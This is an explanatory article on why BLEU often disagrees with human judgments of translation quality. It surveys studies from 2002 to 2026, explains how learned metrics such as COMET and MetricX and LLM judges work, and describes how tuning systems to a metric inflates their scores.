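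| Output | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on friday the panel passed the new budget | 6/8 | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0 |
| the committee rejected the new budget on friday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 59.5 |
| the committee passed the new budget on friday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 59.5 |
| the committee approved a new budget on friday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 50.0 |
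| the committee approved the new budget on monday | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 84.1 |

The first output is a sound paraphrase, but it scores 0 because no run of four words matches the reference. SacreBLEU's default smoothing raises the score to 27.1. The second output states the opposite of the committee's decision, but scores more than twice that.

The third output replaces "approved" with a harmless synonym and gets the same score as the one with "rejected". BLEU checks only whether a word is in the reference, so it treats all words that aren't there alike. The score also depends on where an error falls. Writing "a" for "the", which many readers would miss, lowers the score more than reversing the decision does, and the wrong day at the end of the sentence lowers it least. An MQM rater would probably mark "rejected" and "monday" as major errors and "a" as a minor one at most.

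Standard BLEU still gives every word equal weight, although Babych and Hartley proposed in 2004 that the words carrying most of a text's content should count more.

### One score for many word orders

BLEU rewards matching n-grams wherever they stand in the sentence. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, used this fact to estimate how many different sentences share a score. They cut an output at every point where two neighbouring words don't form a 2-gram found in the reference. Every matching n-gram lies inside one of the resulting pieces, so moving the pieces around can't lose a match. An output of k words with b matching 2-grams has k − b pieces, and the number of possible orders is

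$$(k-b)! = (k-b) \times (k-b-1) \times \dots \times 1$$

The output with "rejected" has eight words, and its five matching 2-grams join them into three pieces: "the committee", "rejected" and "the new budget on friday". There are six ways to order these pieces. One of them, "the new budget on friday rejected the committee", also scores 59.5.

The number of ways to reorder a translation without lowering its BLEU score grows very quickly with length. One output from NIST's 2005 evaluation of translation systems had 18 tokens and ten matching 2-grams. Splitting it wherever a 2-gram didn't match gives eight pieces, which can be arranged in 40,320 orders. For some sentences from the system with the second-highest BLEU score, the number exceeded 10<sup>73</sup>. Words that don't match any reference can also be replaced without changing the score. The 18-token output contained "when" and "taken",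 which were in none of its four references, and Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out that it would have scored the same with "black" and "helicopters" instead.

Real systems don't shuffle their output at random, and the number of orders shrinks as translations get closer to the reference. The calculation shows that two translations with equal BLEU scores can differ greatly in quality, but not how often they do.

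Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore looked for cases in real evaluations. They compared two Arabic–English translations of a sentence about the Iranian minister Kharazi, who was going to boycott a conference:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 27 | 24 |
| Matching 2-grams | 20 | 19 |
| Matching 3-grams | 15 | 15 |
| Matching 4-grams | 10 | 12 |
| Adequacy, two judges (1 to 5) | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |
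| Fluency, two judges (1 to 5) | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |

The counts are similar, but only the second output makes clear that Kharazi is staying away. It uses "will not attend" where the reference has "would boycott", so BLEU gives that phrase no credit.

The second output came from the entry that people ranked first in the whole Arabic–English evaluation and BLEU ranked sixth. This entry was only partly automatic, because people who knew only English had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. The other six entries that the paper compares were statistical systems trained on the same texts, and most had been tuned to maximise BLEU. Excluding the edited entry raised the squared Pearson correlation between BLEU and adequacy from 0.14 to 0.87, and between BLEU and fluency from 0.002 to 0.74.

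BLEU can also underrate a fully automatic system. Callison-Burch and colleagues tested Systran, a French–English program built on hand-written rules, against two statistical systems. They trained one on 14–15 million words per language and the other on a sixty-fourth of that text, choosing the amount so that its BLEU score would be close to Systran's but still higher. BLEU thus ranked Systran last. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran. A statistical system builds its output from phrases found in human translations, so it tends to reproduce common wordings. A rule-based system may choose a correct but less common wording, which the reference is less likely to contain.

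### Words with many endings

In languages with rich inflection, a small change in grammar can stop words from matching even when the translation is correct. Suppose a translator writes "the committee approved the new budget" and a system writes "the new budget was approved by the committee". In English, all three words of "the new budget" match. In Esperanto, a direct object and its adjective take the ending -n, so the translator would write "la novan buĝeton" and the system "la nova buĝeto", and only "la" would match in that phrase.

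In many natural languages, BLEU gives no credit for a word that differs from the reference only in case, gender, number or tense. Researchers have described this problem in detail for Arabic. A metric that compares sequences of characters, such as chrF, gives partial credit for matching "nova" with "novan".

### References that follow the source too closely

The reference translation can also cause BLEU to disagree with human judges. Translators often work phrase by phrase and keep the order of the original, which produces a slightly foreign style that linguists call *translationese*. If the reference is in this style, a system that translates literally will match it more often than one that writes natural sentences.

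Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested this on English–German texts from WMT's 2019 contest. They hired linguists to paraphrase the official German references. The first instructions produced only minor changes, so the team asked the linguists to change as much as they could without altering the meaning, using synonyms and different sentence structures. Then they scored three systems against both kinds of reference:

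- The first had learned only from English sentences paired with German translations.
- The second added *automatic post-editing*, in which another model rewrites the output to make it more natural.
- The third added *back-translation*, in which a model translates ordinary German text into English to create more training pairs. The system then learns to produce German that people originally wrote in German.

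| | Paired text only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0 to 100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, official reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the official reference, BLEU gave its highest score to the system that people liked least. With the paraphrased reference, it ranked all three systems in the same order as people did. This agreement is weaker evidence than the disagreement, because the systems are only 0.2 points apart, although a second set of paraphrases gave the same order. The disagreement with the official reference is harder to dismiss, because post-editing improved the human rating by 1.6 points but lowered BLEU by 4.8. A developer would normally take that drop in BLEU as proof that post-editing had failed.

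A similar reversal occurred among the contest entries. Facebook's system had the highest human score, but with the official reference it ranked only sixth on BLEU among the seven entries that people rated best. With the paraphrased reference it ranked first, and BLEU put the seven in the same order as people did, apart from some ties. The improvement was smaller over all 22 entries. Freitag and colleagues found that *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs that a metric orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly, rose from 0.72 to 0.79, which means that the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 86% to about 90%.

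The matching n-grams help explain the difference. In the output of Facebook's system, the 4-gram that most often matched the official reference was ", sagte er ." ("he said" with its punctuation), with 28 matches. These matches show little more than that the system kept the English sentence structure. The most frequent matches against the paraphrases included the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". It matched only three times, but each match shows that the system got a fact right.

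A more accurate reference doesn't necessarily make BLEU more reliable. Raters gave the official references 85.3 for adequacy and the paraphrased references 81.8, yet BLEU ranked systems better when it used the paraphrases. Freitag and colleagues suspect the lower rating is partly unfair, because a translation that follows the source word for word is easier to check.

Extra references didn't solve the problem either. When Freitag and colleagues commissioned a second German translation and used it together with the first, τ was 0.75, slightly below the 0.76 for the new translation alone. IBM had expected several references to cover the legitimate variety of translations, but two translators who both follow the source closely provide less variety than that. Adding the paraphrases to these two references left τ at 0.75, because most of the n-grams that matched the paraphrases already matched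 the ordinary translations.

### The evidence from 2002

BLEU became popular despite these weaknesses because its first tests showed almost perfect agreement with human judges. For Chinese to English, Papineni and colleagues drew 50 sentences at random from a set of 500 and collected five translations of each, three by machine systems and two by people. Twenty judges rated the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the ten judges who were native English speakers and knew no Chinese, and 0.96 for the ten who were native Chinese speakers and also knew English. A similar test on Arabic, with three machine systems and two human translators, gave a correlation of 0.98.

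Each of these correlations comes from five points, and two of the five are human translators. In 2002, people translated far better than machines, so the points were likely to form a low group and a high group. A metric can then reach a high correlation just by telling the groups apart, as these invented scores show:

| Translator | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 8 | 2.2 |
| Machine B | 10 | 2.1 |
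| Machine C | 12 | 2.0 |
| Person D | 25 | 4.0 |
| Person E | 27 | 4.2 |

BLEU scores and human judgments have a Pearson correlation of 0.97, but BLEU ranks the three machines in the reverse of the judges' order. A developer choosing by BLEU would have picked the machine the judges rated lowest.

Even without this grouping, five points would leave a wide margin of error. For a correlation of 0.96, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to nearly 1. The formula also assumes that the five translators were a random sample of all those BLEU might be used to score, which they were not. Having many sentences and judges makes each point more precise but doesn't increase the number of points.

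### What later tests found

Many researchers have since repeated the comparison. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. He left out any based on fewer than five systems or texts, because five is the smallest number for which a rank correlation can be statistically significant. The 2002 tests compared five systems, so they just meet this minimum.

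Reiter borrowed his thresholds from medicine, where researchers ask whether a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's health. He called a correlation between BLEU and human judgments high if it was at least 0.85, medium if it was between 0.70 and 0.85, and low if it was below 0.70. Most correlations were medium or high for whole translation systems, but they were poor for single texts and for programs that write text without translating it.

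The results also varied greatly between tests that should have been alike. Every year from 2007 to 2016, WMT compared BLEU with human rankings of news translations between English and German. For German to English, the correlation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, it ranged from −0.43 in 2009, when systems with higher BLEU scores tended to get lower human rankings, to 0.83 in 2013. WMT changed the type of correlation it used in 2014, but most of the variation occurred before that. Reiter concluded that a good result in one setting doesn't predict how BLEU will perform in the next. He also noted that none of the 34 papers had tested whether BLEU predicts how useful a translation is to real users.

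Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, offer a possible explanation for the low values up to 2012. Several strong rule-based systems took part in those years, and BLEU tended to underrate them, as it had underrated Systran. By 2016 few were left, and statistical systems had mostly overtaken them in human rankings too.

High correlations can be just as misleading. Mathur and colleagues re-examined the results of WMT's 2019 contest and looked for outliers, which they defined as systems with human scores unusually far from the median. They calculated Pearson's r for BLEU with and without them:

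| Language pair | Systems | Outliers | r, all systems | r, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Chinese–English | 15 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

In most of these pairs, the outliers had inflated the correlation. In one extreme case, YiSi-2, a metric in the contest that compares the output with the source text instead of a reference, had a correlation of 0.92 for English–German with the outliers and −0.01 without them, so it was useless for ranking the other 20 systems. For Gujarati–English, the outlier had lowered the correlation because BLEU gave it too high a score. Removing that system hides a real error, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only one of the two figures.

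Mathur and colleagues also tested the common belief that metrics fail on the best systems. WMT's organisers had found that, for 7 of 18 language pairs, correlations fell towards zero or below it as they narrowed the comparison to the top four systems. Mathur and colleagues calculated the correlation for every group of four neighbours in the human ranking. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was −1 for the systems in first to fourth place and 1 for those in second to fifth. Exchanging one system reversed the result, so four points are too few to support any conclusion. Correlations were just as erratic among weak and middling systems, so these data can't show whether BLEU works less well on good translations.

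Comparing pairs of systems avoids some of these difficulties. Mathur and colleagues tested 1,362 pairs from the contest for significant differences in human scores and in BLEU. When the difference in BLEU was not significant, human judges still rated one system better in half of the pairs. When the difference in BLEU was significant but no more than 3 points, more than half of the pairs had no significant difference in human scores. Even when the gap was 3 to 5 points, the judges rated about a quarter of the pairs as similar in quality.

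Some of these disagreements may come from problems with the human scores. Those scores were collected by direct assessment, and professional raters using MQM later contradicted some of that method's results from WMT 2020. A significance test on human scores can also miss a small but real difference between systems. But neither problem makes BLEU a better guide for choosing between two systems, because a developer who relies on BLEU has no human scores to correct it with.

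### Three studies from 2026

Most of this evidence concerns older systems. Three recent studies compared BLEU with human ratings of newer systems, on material harder to translate than news.

Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen into English. Experts marked the errors with a version of MQM and gave each translation a score out of 100. These are three of the largest disagreements, with BLEU on the same scale:

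| Translation | Expert score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Drug treatise, passage 6, ChatGPT | 95.7 | 9.1 |
| Drug treatise, passage 6, Claude | 97.9 | 13.8 |
| Drug treatise, passage 7, ChatGPT | 97.8 | 17.6 |

All three come from a treatise on drugs that nobody had translated into English before. A member of the team wrote the only reference. The other text in the study, a work on the theory of bodily mixtures, has two published translations, and BLEU could match either. BLEU averaged 33.3 for this text and 17.1 for the drug treatise. After Zainaldin and colleagues set aside the three hardest drug passages, the average expert scores for the two texts were only 2.1 points apart, but BLEU was still 47% lower for the drug treatise. The second reference probably explains part of that gap. The models may also have seen the published translations during training and picked up some of their wording.

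BLEU's correlation with the expert scores was −0.08 within the text on mixtures and 0.42 within the drug treatise. The translations of the text on mixtures were nearly all good, with an average score of 95.2, so there was little variation for a metric to predict, and none of the other six metrics did noticeably better. In the drug treatise, all three models failed on two passages full of rare ingredients, and most of the agreement came from detecting these failures, as with WMT's outliers. When the team used ranks instead of scores, which limits the influence of extreme cases, BLEU's correlation on the drug treatise was no longer significant.

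In Wang and Di (2026), *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, BLEU was at best slightly better than guessing at ranking whole systems. They chose 500 passages from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* that depend on idioms, customs or beliefs, and had eight language models translate them into Japanese. Sixteen students and professors, half Chinese and half Japanese, rated the translations. Kendall's τ between BLEU and the human ranking of the eight models was below 0.1. If there were no ties, BLEU agreed with the human ranking on at most 15 of the 28 pairs of models, while guessing would agree on 14 on average.

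In the same study, three other metrics, all neural, had τ values between 0.21 and 0.36. With only eight systems, though, random rankings would produce τ values with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the study can't establish that these metrics are better than BLEU. The reference, a respected translation by Ito Sohei, provides stronger evidence that BLEU failed here. Professors rated its readability 4.52 out of 5, but students rated it only 3.70, lower than some of the models' translations. In interviews, the professors said they valued language that suited the age of the novel, while the students preferred text that was easy to read. BLEU rewards similarity to Ito's wording, but the raters disagreed about whether his style was good.

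The results for Esperanto are more mixed. de Gibert and de Gibert (2026), in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, sampled 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto. One person per direction chose the best and the worst of three systems' translations. Comparing individual translations two at a time, they found the following agreement with the human choices:

| Direction | BLEU: pairs in the right order | BLEU: average τ | chrF++: pairs in the right order |
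|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to Esperanto | 52.2% | 0.06 | 55.8% |
| Esperanto to Spanish | 66.8% | 0.36 | 67.2% |

BLEU agreed with the human judge hardly more often than chance on translations into Esperanto. chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, did only slightly better, so Esperanto's word endings may not be the main cause. A difference of 3.6 percentage points could easily be chance with fewer than 300 pairs in each direction. A different person judged each direction, which could also explain part of the gap between the two directions.

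BLEU did better at system level. The automatic metrics broadly matched both annotators in ranking NLLB, a model built to translate among some 200 languages, first of the three systems. This was an easy case, because the annotators preferred NLLB's translations about half the time, far more often than either rival's.

### Does BLEU work for similar systems?

Defenders of BLEU can reply that many of these failures come from misusing it. IBM designed it for developers to score whole test sets as they tried out changes to a system. Despite their criticisms, Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system, comparing systems that work in similar ways and tuning a system's settings. They advised against using it to compare radically different systems, or to look for improvements that it represents poorly or that affect only a few sentences. Reiter likewise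 supports BLEU as a quick check during development, but not as the main evidence for a claim in a published paper.

This defence answers several of the objections. The sentences about the committee, the passages from Galen and the Esperanto comparisons all concern single segments, where BLEU's designers didn't expect it to be accurate. Systran and the edited entry in NIST's evaluation worked differently from their competitors. Without the edited entry, BLEU agreed strongly with human judges on the remaining systems, which shared a method and training texts, though this result rests on only six data points.

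However, BLEU can be unreliable even when the systems use the same general technology. It still made the same kinds of error when Mathur and colleagues kept only the neural systems that researchers had submitted to WMT. The eight models that translated *Dream of the Red Chamber* were also all large language models, and BLEU compared them on 500 passages. Kocmi and colleagues found BLEU far less reliable for systems from different teams than for versions of one system.

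BLEU can mislead even when developers compare versions of one system. The three English–German systems that Freitag and colleagues scored against paraphrases shared their basic training data, and the test set had 1,997 sentences. Developers use BLEU to evaluate changes such as adding post-editing or back-translation to an existing system. Both methods made the German less literal, so BLEU fell when people saw an improvement. A larger test set wouldn't have removed this bias.

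The defence therefore holds only if a change to the system leaves its style of wording roughly the same. That may not be true in a scaling study, even if all the models share their training data and method. If the larger models translate less literally, BLEU may understate how much they have improved, or even fall as they get better.

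## Are learned metrics better than BLEU?

A *learned metric* is a neural network trained on human ratings of past translations to predict how people would rate a new one. Unlike BLEU, it can give credit for "passed the budget" when the reference has "approved the budget". In tests from 2021 to 2024, the best learned metrics agreed with human ratings much better than BLEU did. In WMT's 2025 contest, however, BLEU ranked translation systems more accurately than two leading learned metrics, COMET-22 and MetricX-25. This was partly because some developers now build translation systems to score well on learned metrics, which makes those metrics less reliable as tests.

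### How COMET turns three texts into a score

COMET is a family of learned metrics, and WMT uses the 2022 version, COMET-22, as a standard point of comparison. It takes the source text, the system's output and a reference, and produces a score in four steps:

1. XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in about 100 languages, processes each of the three texts separately. It turns every token into a *vector*, here a list of 1,024 numbers. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, even across languages.
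2. COMET averages the token vectors within each text. This leaves one vector for the source (s), one for the output (h) and one for the reference (r).
3. It compares the output's vector with the other two, by multiplying them number by number (written ⊙) and by taking the absolute differences. It joins the results to h and r to make one long vector, x.
4. A smaller network turns x into a single number, which is the score.

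The long vector is

$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

As an invented example, if each vector had only two numbers, an output of (0.8, 0.1) and a reference of (0.7, 0.3) would give products of (0.56, 0.03) and absolute differences of (0.1, 0.2).

The network learns from human ratings how the products and differences should affect the score. During training, it predicts scores for translations that people have already rated, and the training program adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues explain in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (2024) that COMET-22 was trained on direct assessment scores from WMT's 2017 to 2019 contests and on a second collection of rated translations. It can therefore misjudge a translation if those ratings seldom covered its language, type of text or kinds of error.

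COMET-22 scores normally fall between 0 and 1, and good systems score very close together. In WMT's 2025 data, a COMET-22 gap of 0.017 between two systems was as likely to reflect a significant difference in human ratings as a gap of 3.0 BLEU.

### MetricX, reference-free metrics and LLM judges

MetricX, Google's learned metric, takes the source, the reference and the output as a single input, so the network can compare individual words across the texts before it reduces them to one vector. MetricX-25 is based on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained it first on direct assessment scores and then on a mixture of those and MQM scores, with a label in the input to show the type of score. They also added artificial examples of kinds of bad translation that are rare in WMT's data, such as a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. MetricX predicts an error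 penalty, so a lower score is better.

A *reference-free metric* compares the output with the source alone. One example is COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET-22 trained on the same ratings. Such a metric can score text that nobody has translated before, and a poor reference can't distort its scores. MetricX-25 works with or without a reference, and the reference makes little difference. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* reports that, on WMT's 2024 data, adding a reference raised segment-level accuracy from 54.8% to 55.5% for English–German and from 56.7% to 57.7% for Japanese–Chinese, but lowered it from 69.3% to 69.1% for English–Spanish. *PEAR* (2026) introduced reference-free metrics that take two translations of the same source and predict which is better and by how much. These outperformed otherwise identical metrics that scored one translation at a time.

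An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to rate translations, with no need for training on human ratings. For WMT's 2025 contest, Lavie and colleagues gave 12 such models the same instructions, based on ESA, without any rated examples. Other judges have more elaborate instructions. For example, Tencent's TransRubric makes a model list each error with its type and severity before giving a score from 0 to 100.

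LLM judges can be more consistent than people. When TransRubric scored the same translations ten times, the standard deviation averaged 3.3 points, against 15.6 among Tencent's ten human annotators. But a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake, so *Hy-MT3* also measured how often each rater preferred the same translation as a panel of experts. TransRubric agreed with the panel on 59.9% of pairs and the annotators on 54.7% on average, although three of the ten annotators agreed more often than TransRubric did.

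BERTScore and YiSi-1 lie between BLEU and COMET. They match words in the output with words in the reference by the similarity of their vectors, so a synonym earns partial credit, but nobody has trained them on human ratings. The table lists the metrics that matter most in the WMT results:

| Metric | Texts it uses besides the output | Trained on human ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | Reference | No |
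| BERTScore, YiSi-1 | Reference | No |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | Yes |
| COMETKiwi | Source | Yes |
| MetricX-25 | Source, and a reference if there is one | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | Source | No |

### The case against BLEU, 2021 to 2024

In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi, Federmann and others at Microsoft compared metrics with human judgments of thousands of translation systems. They measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often a metric gives the higher score to the better of two systems. COMET was the most accurate, and BLEU was among the less accurate metrics. They argued that developers who relied on BLEU alone had made bad decisions about which systems to release. WMT adopted pairwise accuracy for its own tests of metrics from 2021 to 2023, and the subtitle of its 2022 results included the words "Stop Using BLEU".

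In WMT's 2024 test, Freitag and colleagues examined whether learned metrics still worked when large language models did much of the translating. They measured the metrics' agreement with MQM ratings in two ways, across three language pairs: English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese.

For whole systems they used *soft pairwise accuracy*, which Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. Ordinary pairwise accuracy treats a narrow win and a clear win alike. The soft version runs a significance test on each pair of systems, once with the human scores and once with the metric's, and averages the following credit over all pairs:

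$$1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|$$

Each p is a one-sided p-value, close to 0 if the first system is clearly better and close to 1 if the second is. In a made-up example, the human ratings give a p-value of 0.02. A metric with a p-value of 0.10 then gets a credit of 0.92, while a metric with a p-value of 0.90, which points to the second system, gets 0.12. Guessing gets about 0.5 on average.

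The segment-level evaluation compared different systems' translations of the same source segment and counted how often the metric and the raters agreed on which was better, or agreed that the two were tied. Few metrics give two translations exactly the same score, so the evaluation found a threshold for each metric and counted smaller differences as ties.

These are some of the scores, averaged over both levels and all three language pairs:

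| Metric | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| MetaMetrics-MT, a combination of several metrics | 0.725 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.721 |
| COMET-22 | 0.688 |
| sentinel-cand, a probe that uses only the output | 0.650 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.640 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.630 |
| chrF | 0.608 |
| BLEU | 0.589 |
| sentinel-src, a probe that uses only the source | 0.513 |

Freitag and colleagues sorted the metrics into ten groups by statistical significance, and BLEU was in the ninth. Only one submitted metric, XLsimMqm, ranked lower, in the last group with two of the probes.

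The *sentinel* probes are learned metrics deliberately denied information needed to judge a translation properly. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a source the same score, so its result of 0.513 is roughly the baseline for a metric with no information about the translations. BLEU was only 0.076 above that. Sentinel-cand has nothing to compare a translation with, yet it beat BLEU by 0.061. It may have done so by recognising the style of better systems, so part of a learned metric's agreement with people could come from style too.

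One mistake in the 2024 contest probably hurt metrics that use references. For transcribed speech in the English–German and English–Spanish tests, the raters compared translations with an automatic transcript that contained errors, while the human translators had worked from a correct version. The raters therefore marked faithful human translations as wrong. On English–German speech, the two human translations got penalties of 4.92 and 4.96, compared with 3.60 for GPT-4. This would have hurt BLEU, which rewards similarity to a human translation, but COMET-22 also uses the reference and still finished well ahead of BLEU.

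### BLEU overtakes COMET in 2025

WMT's 2025 test was broader and harder. It covered 16 language pairs, including English into Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic, and professional translators wrote references for 14 of them. The source texts came from news, short stories, social media and speech. An automatic estimator selected texts that were likely to be difficult, and the segments were long, often whole paragraphs. About 20 systems translated the texts for each language pair. Human raters evaluated the translations using ESA for 14 pairs and MQM for the other two.

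To save effort, people rated only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF. This may have favored string-based metrics, which can more easily distinguish translations when their wording differs.

Lavie and colleagues tested 48 metrics and judges with the same two measures as in 2024. These results are averages over the 14 language pairs with references:

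| Metric | Single segments | Whole systems | Whole systems, without those likely to be tuned to metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.543 | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.530 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| sentinel-cand | 0.494 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
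| COMETKiwi | 0.484 | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| sentinel-src | 0.193 | 0.509 | 0.495 |

BLEU ranked systems more accurately than COMET-22 and MetricX-25 and far more accurately than COMETKiwi. GPT-4.1 and four other LLM judges, including Claude 4 at 0.833, were more accurate than BLEU. The other seven LLM judges were less accurate than BLEU, and the weakest, Mistral 7B, scored 0.527, which is close to random guessing.

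On single segments, the top three metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which is trained on human ratings. BLEU scored slightly below them and just above COMET-22. The LLM judges did poorly, with Claude 4 reaching only 0.352. Ties may explain some of this. Sentinel-src, which gives every translation of a source the same score, gets credit only when the human raters also tied, and it scored 0.193. A judge that gives many translations the same round number would lose credit in the same way.

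TASER-Ref, a judge built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, had the best overall average. It scored 0.846 on whole systems and 0.549 on segments, beating BLEU on both.

BLEU can't score English–Italian or English–Maasai, the two language pairs that have no reference translations. On these pairs, GEMBA-v2, a judge based on a small version of GPT-4.1, scored 0.764 at system level, while MetricX-25 scored 0.583.

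### Why did the order change?

Lavie and colleagues first checked whether their measure had caused the result. To calculate soft pairwise accuracy, they resampled the segments many times and averaged the segment scores in each sample, which isn't how corpus scores for BLEU or chrF should be calculated. They therefore repeated the analysis with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which can use correctly calculated corpus scores. BLEU scored 0.767 instead of 0.770 and COMET-22 0.701 instead of 0.709, so the averaging doesn't explain the result.

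They then removed the translation systems whose developers might have tuned them to score well on a metric, leaving mainly general language models and public translation services. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756, while BLEU barely changed. The removed systems therefore account for all of COMET-22's deficit against BLEU, but not for the loss of its clear 2024 lead. Sentinel-cand rose by 0.112, the most of any metric in the table. Since it scores the output alone, the removed systems probably produced text that looked better than it was.

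Lavie and colleagues suggest several other causes: difficult source texts, longer segments, fewer segments per language pair, and a wider range of languages and translation quality. They couldn't separate these effects. MetricX-25's results are consistent with the new data being harder for learned metrics. Its soft pairwise accuracy averaged 0.876 on nine language pairs from 2024, compared with 0.711 in 2025, although the languages and systems also differed.

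Length alone probably doesn't explain this. SEGALE-QE, another entry, adapts MetricX to long texts by splitting them into sentences and matching each translated sentence with its source. It scored 0.654 on whole systems, lower than the 0.681 for MetricX-25's reference-free version.

The wider range of languages brought a new kind of failure. Some systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric detected *catastrophic* translations, those with an ESA score below 10. They used F1, a measure that combines the share of failures a method finds with the share of its warnings that are right:

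| Detector | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| sentinel-src | 76% | 18% | 8% |

In Arabic, failures were so common that flagging almost every translation would score about 76%, and none of the three automatic methods did much better. COMET-22 detected failures better than BLEU in Serbian but worse in Bhojpuri. So although BLEU ranks whole systems well, it may not detect useless translations.

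BLEU's result also depended on good references. In five language pairs, raters had ranked the human reference above every machine system, but in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German they had ranked it in the middle. System-level agreement was lower in the second group by 0.151 for BLEU, 0.152 for chrF and 0.163 for YiSi-1, but it fell by just 0.043 for COMET-22 and 0.030 for GPT-4.1. The groups are small and contain different languages, so reference quality may not be the only cause. Still, the five metrics that score a translation only by its similarity to the reference had the largest drops, as one would expect if reference quality were the cause.

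### What happens when a metric becomes a target

Developers can build a metric into a translation system in several ways. They can use it as the reward in training, so that the system learns to produce translations that score highly. They can also have the system generate many candidate translations and pick the one that a reference-free metric scores highest, which is called *quality estimation re-ranking*. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, the system picks the candidate that is most similar to all the others, as measured by a metric.

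Each method exploits the metric's errors along with its knowledge. Suppose a system writes three versions of a sentence, with these invented scores:

| Version | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 80 |
| B | 74 | 86 |
| C | 79 | 78 |

A system that outputs its first attempt, A, gets a metric score of 80. A system that uses the metric to choose among its attempts outputs B and gets 86, though people would rate it 8 points lower. The metric's errors normally cancel in part over a large test set, but they no longer do when it is used for selection, which tends to keep translations it scores too high and discard those it scores too low. Such a system may still translate better on average, but the metric exaggerates the improvement.

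If a system is tuned on one metric, evaluating it with a closely related one only partly protects against inflated scores. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi were trained on the same ratings, so they are likely to share some mistakes, and a system tuned on one may score unfairly well on the other.

The bias can also affect which systems people rate. In 2025, WMT's organisers chose systems for human evaluation partly by their automatic scores. When they published those scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they warned that the ranking might favour systems that used re-ranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding. The systems used to test the metrics may therefore have included more such systems than a random sample would have.

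Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that was used in its training. BLEU meets this condition today largely because few developers still optimise for it, and it would lose this advantage if they tuned systems on it again.

### References chosen by metrics

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) used metrics to create references for WMT's 2026 contest. Ten language pairs had no human reference, so they built *pseudo-references*, which are machine translations used as references. They included six more pairs for comparison. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with various prompts, producing up to 26 candidates per document. Reference-free metrics scored the candidates, and a program chose the one with the best average rank on MetricX-24 and CometKiwi.

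A language identifier then flagged 154 of the chosen documents as being in the wrong language. Nine of these flags were errors, because the identifier had mistaken Indonesian for Malay, which leaves 145 genuine cases. Most came from three languages with a neighbour for which far more training text exists:

| Intended language | Documents | In the wrong language | What the program chose instead |
|---|---|---|---|
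| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | 50 Ukrainian, 13 Russian |
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | 51 Russian, 3 other |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | 13 Russian, 1 other |

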